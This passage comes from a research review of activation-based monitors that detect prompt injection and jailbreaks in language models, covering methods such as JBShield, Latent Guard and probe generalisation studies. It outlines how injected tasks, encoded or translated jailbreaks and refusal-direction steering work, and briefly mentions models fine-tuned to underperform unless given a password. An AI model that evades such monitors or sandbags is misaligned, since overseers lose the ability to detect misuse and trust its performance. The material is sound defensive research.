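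Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied the method to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main dataset has more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's prompt with a retrieved text. In the poisoned examples, the retrieved text contains a second, injected task. At several layers, the researchers recorded the last token's activation, drew 64 groups of clean examples and 64 groups of poisoned ones, with 4,096 examples in each group, and summarised each group's clusters and loops in 41 numbers.

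In all six models, clusters in the poisoned groups merged at larger distances. These groups usually had fewer but longer-lasting loops, with exceptions in three models. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression", although the poisoned points are farther apart. They report the same pattern in two models they fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

A simple classifier that used these summaries identified every test group correctly. But each group contained 4,096 prompts, and a security system has to judge one prompt at a time. If poisoned prompts scored only 0.1 standard deviations higher than clean ones on some measure, a threshold halfway between the two averages would classify 52 per cent of single prompts correctly, but 99.9 per cent of groups of 4,096, because averaging removes most of the random variation. The training and test groups also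 can't be independent. They must share many prompts, because 64 groups of 4,096 need about 262,000 examples, several times as many as the dataset contains.

Fay and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on single activations from Mistral 7B. The best was 99.5 per cent accurate in layer 1 and 100 per cent in layers 8, 16, 24 and 32, so persistent homology can add almost nothing as a detector. The researchers value it mainly as a description of how the two sets of activations differ, and they don't try to interpret the loops.

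Two of their other measurements do apply to single prompts. The first plots each coordinate of an activation against its value in the next layer, giving a cloud of points for each prompt. On average, the clouds for clean prompts started out more complex than those for poisoned prompts, but they became simpler in later layers while the poisoned ones became more complex. The second measures how evenly the activations nearest to a prompt's are spread over different directions. In the middle layers, this spread was higher than normal for injected instructions that the model carried out or ignored, but low for those it refused. The geometry therefore depends partly on how the model responds to an attack, as well as on whether there is one.

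### Harmful but not refused

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they are about to refuse it, so a model that refuses a request might not represent it as harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting markers.

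The model's activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but by refusal at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay closer to refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, and closer to accepted harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

The researchers used the centroid method to find one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1. Nearly perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so the researchers also tested the difference by steering the model along each one. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. For a request about making a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness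 direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not.

This result is weaker than it looks, because "No" is both the correct answer here and a typical refusal word. The opposite case, a request about making a bomb, is more informative because steering along the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No" even though the request was still harmful. The direction seems to favour refusal words whatever the question. Replying to a reader of the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers left open whether models also represent the idea of declining to answer.

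Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading but left the harmfulness reading high, so a detector can treat that combination as a possible sign of a jailbreak. A low harmfulness reading with a high refusal reading suggests that the model is about to refuse a harmless request. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation of the two concepts in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, their directions differed most in late layers.

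Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, checks whether an activation at the end of the instruction lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It flagged 75 per cent of the jailbreaks of Qwen2 that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to classify harmful text. All of these prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Latent Guard also did better on harmless requests that Qwen2 had wrongly refused, which suggests that it doesn't simply flag more. But those requests aren't typical of harmless requests, so the result doesn't give a false positive rate for everyday use.

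Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness reading. However, harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did, so a detector built from examples of fraud and violence could miss a new category of harm.

### Toxic and jailbreak concepts

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) flag a prompt only when two concepts are present, "toxic" and "jailbreak". To find the "toxic" vector, they pair harmful requests with benign ones at random, subtract one activation from the other, and use SVD to find the main direction of the differences. They find the "jailbreak" vector in the same way, using the differences between jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

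For a new prompt with activation h, JBShield computes two cosines:

toxic score = cos(h − μ_benign, v_toxic)

jailbreak score = cos(h − μ_harmful, v_jailbreak)

Here the μs are the average activations of benign and harmful requests. The two scores can come from different layers, but this example uses a single two-dimensional layer for simplicity. Suppose the benign average is at (0, 0), the harmful average is at (4, 0), the toxic vector is (1, 0), the jailbreak vector is (0, 1), and both thresholds are 0.6.

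| Prompt | Activation | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.45 | No |
| Jailbreak | (3, 3) | 0.71 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Harmless role-play | (0.5, 3) | 0.16 | 0.65 | No |
| Everyday request | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.03 | No |

The detector flags a request only if both scores are high, so it doesn't flag the role-play. It also doesn't flag the plain harmful request, but the model should refuse that anyway. The last row shows a weakness of cosines, which ignore vector length. An everyday request can have a high toxic score even if it contains hardly any of the concept, and only the jailbreak score then prevents a false alarm.

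The researchers tested JBShield on five open models with nine kinds of jailbreak, 850 benign requests and 850 plain harmful ones. Its average accuracy was 0.95 and its average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.94. The results for Mistral-7B with 30 calibration examples of each type varied more:

| Type of jailbreak | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that users shared online | 0.84 | 0.86 |
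| Rewriting by another language model (PAIR) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Splitting up the request (DrAttack) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Translation into Zulu | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Base64 encoding | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If a test has equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign requests, an accuracy of 0.84 and an F1 score of 0.86 correspond to a detection rate of about 98 per cent and a false positive rate of about 30 per cent. Rounding makes the false positive estimate uncertain by several points. A detector with a false positive rate near 30 per cent would produce mostly false alarms where attacks are rare, as in the earlier calculation for images.

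JBShield may have achieved its near-perfect result for Zulu by recognising the format of the prompts rather than the harm in them. In Mistral-7B, the toxic vector from plain harmful requests favoured the words "caution" and "warning", but the jailbreak vector from Zulu prompts favoured "translate", and the one from Base64 prompts favoured "decode". Testing JBShield on harmless questions in Zulu would show whether it flags the language instead of the harm.

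There is some evidence that the vectors affect the model's behaviour. When JBShield adds the toxic vector to a flagged prompt's activations and subtracts the jailbreak vector, the attacks' average success rate falls from 61 to 2 per cent.

### Smaller concepts and single neurons

A broad concept such as "harmful" covers many unrelated things. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a project that combines narrower concepts into rules. A rule for phishing, for example, could include "create content" and "personal information". Those two concepts alone would also match a request to write a CV, so a useful rule needs more conditions. The developers intend people to share these rules, as they already share rules for detecting malicious software. SC Media reports that the method is independent of language but gives no test results.

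Training a probe for each small concept takes labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tried to avoid this by using a model's existing neurons. A neuron might serve as a detector if it rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, as their work on the dispute over neurons suggests. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from open models, based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and readouts of what they contribute to the output.

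The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore help detect a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where there may be no harmful text to classify.

### Prompts from unfamiliar sources

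Most detectors are tested on prompts from the same collections they were trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, hidden instructions and ordinary text. He trained linear probes on 17 of the datasets, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

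A probe for detecting malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with the usual random split, but 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. The probability that a harmless prompt scores higher than a malicious one therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Across four models, the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, which lets a probe succeed by recognising the source. The Enron emails, for example, are all harmless, so anything laid out like an office email looks safe. Fomin looked for such shortcuts among sparse autoencoder features by comparing each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing:

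retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier but 0.1 in one trained without the Enron emails, its retention is 0.05, and it probably responds to something specific to those emails. By this measure, 28 to 44 per cent of the most important features were shortcuts. Single-class datasets were only part of the problem, because the gap was also large, at 12.5 accuracy points, in the five mixed datasets that Fomin analysed separately.

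This is also a case of entanglement, because the directions that identify a prompt's source partly overlap with those that identify an attack. Removing the source directions did not close the gap. No single position in the prompt worked for every dataset. On unseen prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, accuracy was 65 per cent at the last token of the prompt and 43 per cent at the last token of the user's message. On a set of email injections, it was 29 and 71 per cent respectively.

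Probes may also rely on individual words. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on LessWrong, tested harmfulness probes on checkpoints from the training of the language model OLMo. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random. Such a network has not learned a concept of harm, but its activations still differ from word to word. A high AUC on familiar data is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found such a concept. It also does not show how the probe would treat a harmless question such as how to kill a computer process.

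### Is this better than reading the text?

Activation probes can beat ordinary text classifiers. Fomin compared them with Prompt-Guard 2, Llama Guard and a Llama model that judged each prompt, with every detector set to the same false positive rate on benign prompts. The probes did best on hidden instructions and attacks on agents. Part of this advantage may come from extra information, since Prompt-Guard 2 and Llama Guard accept only text and can't receive the tool descriptions involved in attacks on agents.

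*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking the model is a reasonable baseline, but that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. It recommends combining the two by asking the question and then using a probe to read the answer from the activations. If that takes too much computation, the paper favours probes on sparse autoencoder features over probes on raw activations. But Fomin found that raw activations did better on unseen datasets, with an AUC of 0.912 compared with 0.838 for the sparse features.

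These comparisons are stronger evidence for reading activations than for using concept geometry. A linear probe doesn't require knowing how concepts are arranged, and detectors that compare two concepts have not been shown to outperform a well-trained probe on the same layers. The main benefit of comparing concepts may be to explain an alarm, for example by distinguishing a successful jailbreak from a request the model was going to refuse.

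Probes also take little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway, but written assessments now take little too. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. The intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the assessment requires only a short instruction and a few words of output. With Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, at a 1 per cent false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. But the system has been in use since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

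Concept readings might still help when a jailbreak distorts both the model's answer and its written assessment. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a harmfulness reading can remain accurate under some of these attacks. Researchers could test this by comparing concept readings with written assessments on the same jailbroken conversations. Attackers who know about a detector can often evade it, so the test could include attacks designed to fool each method.
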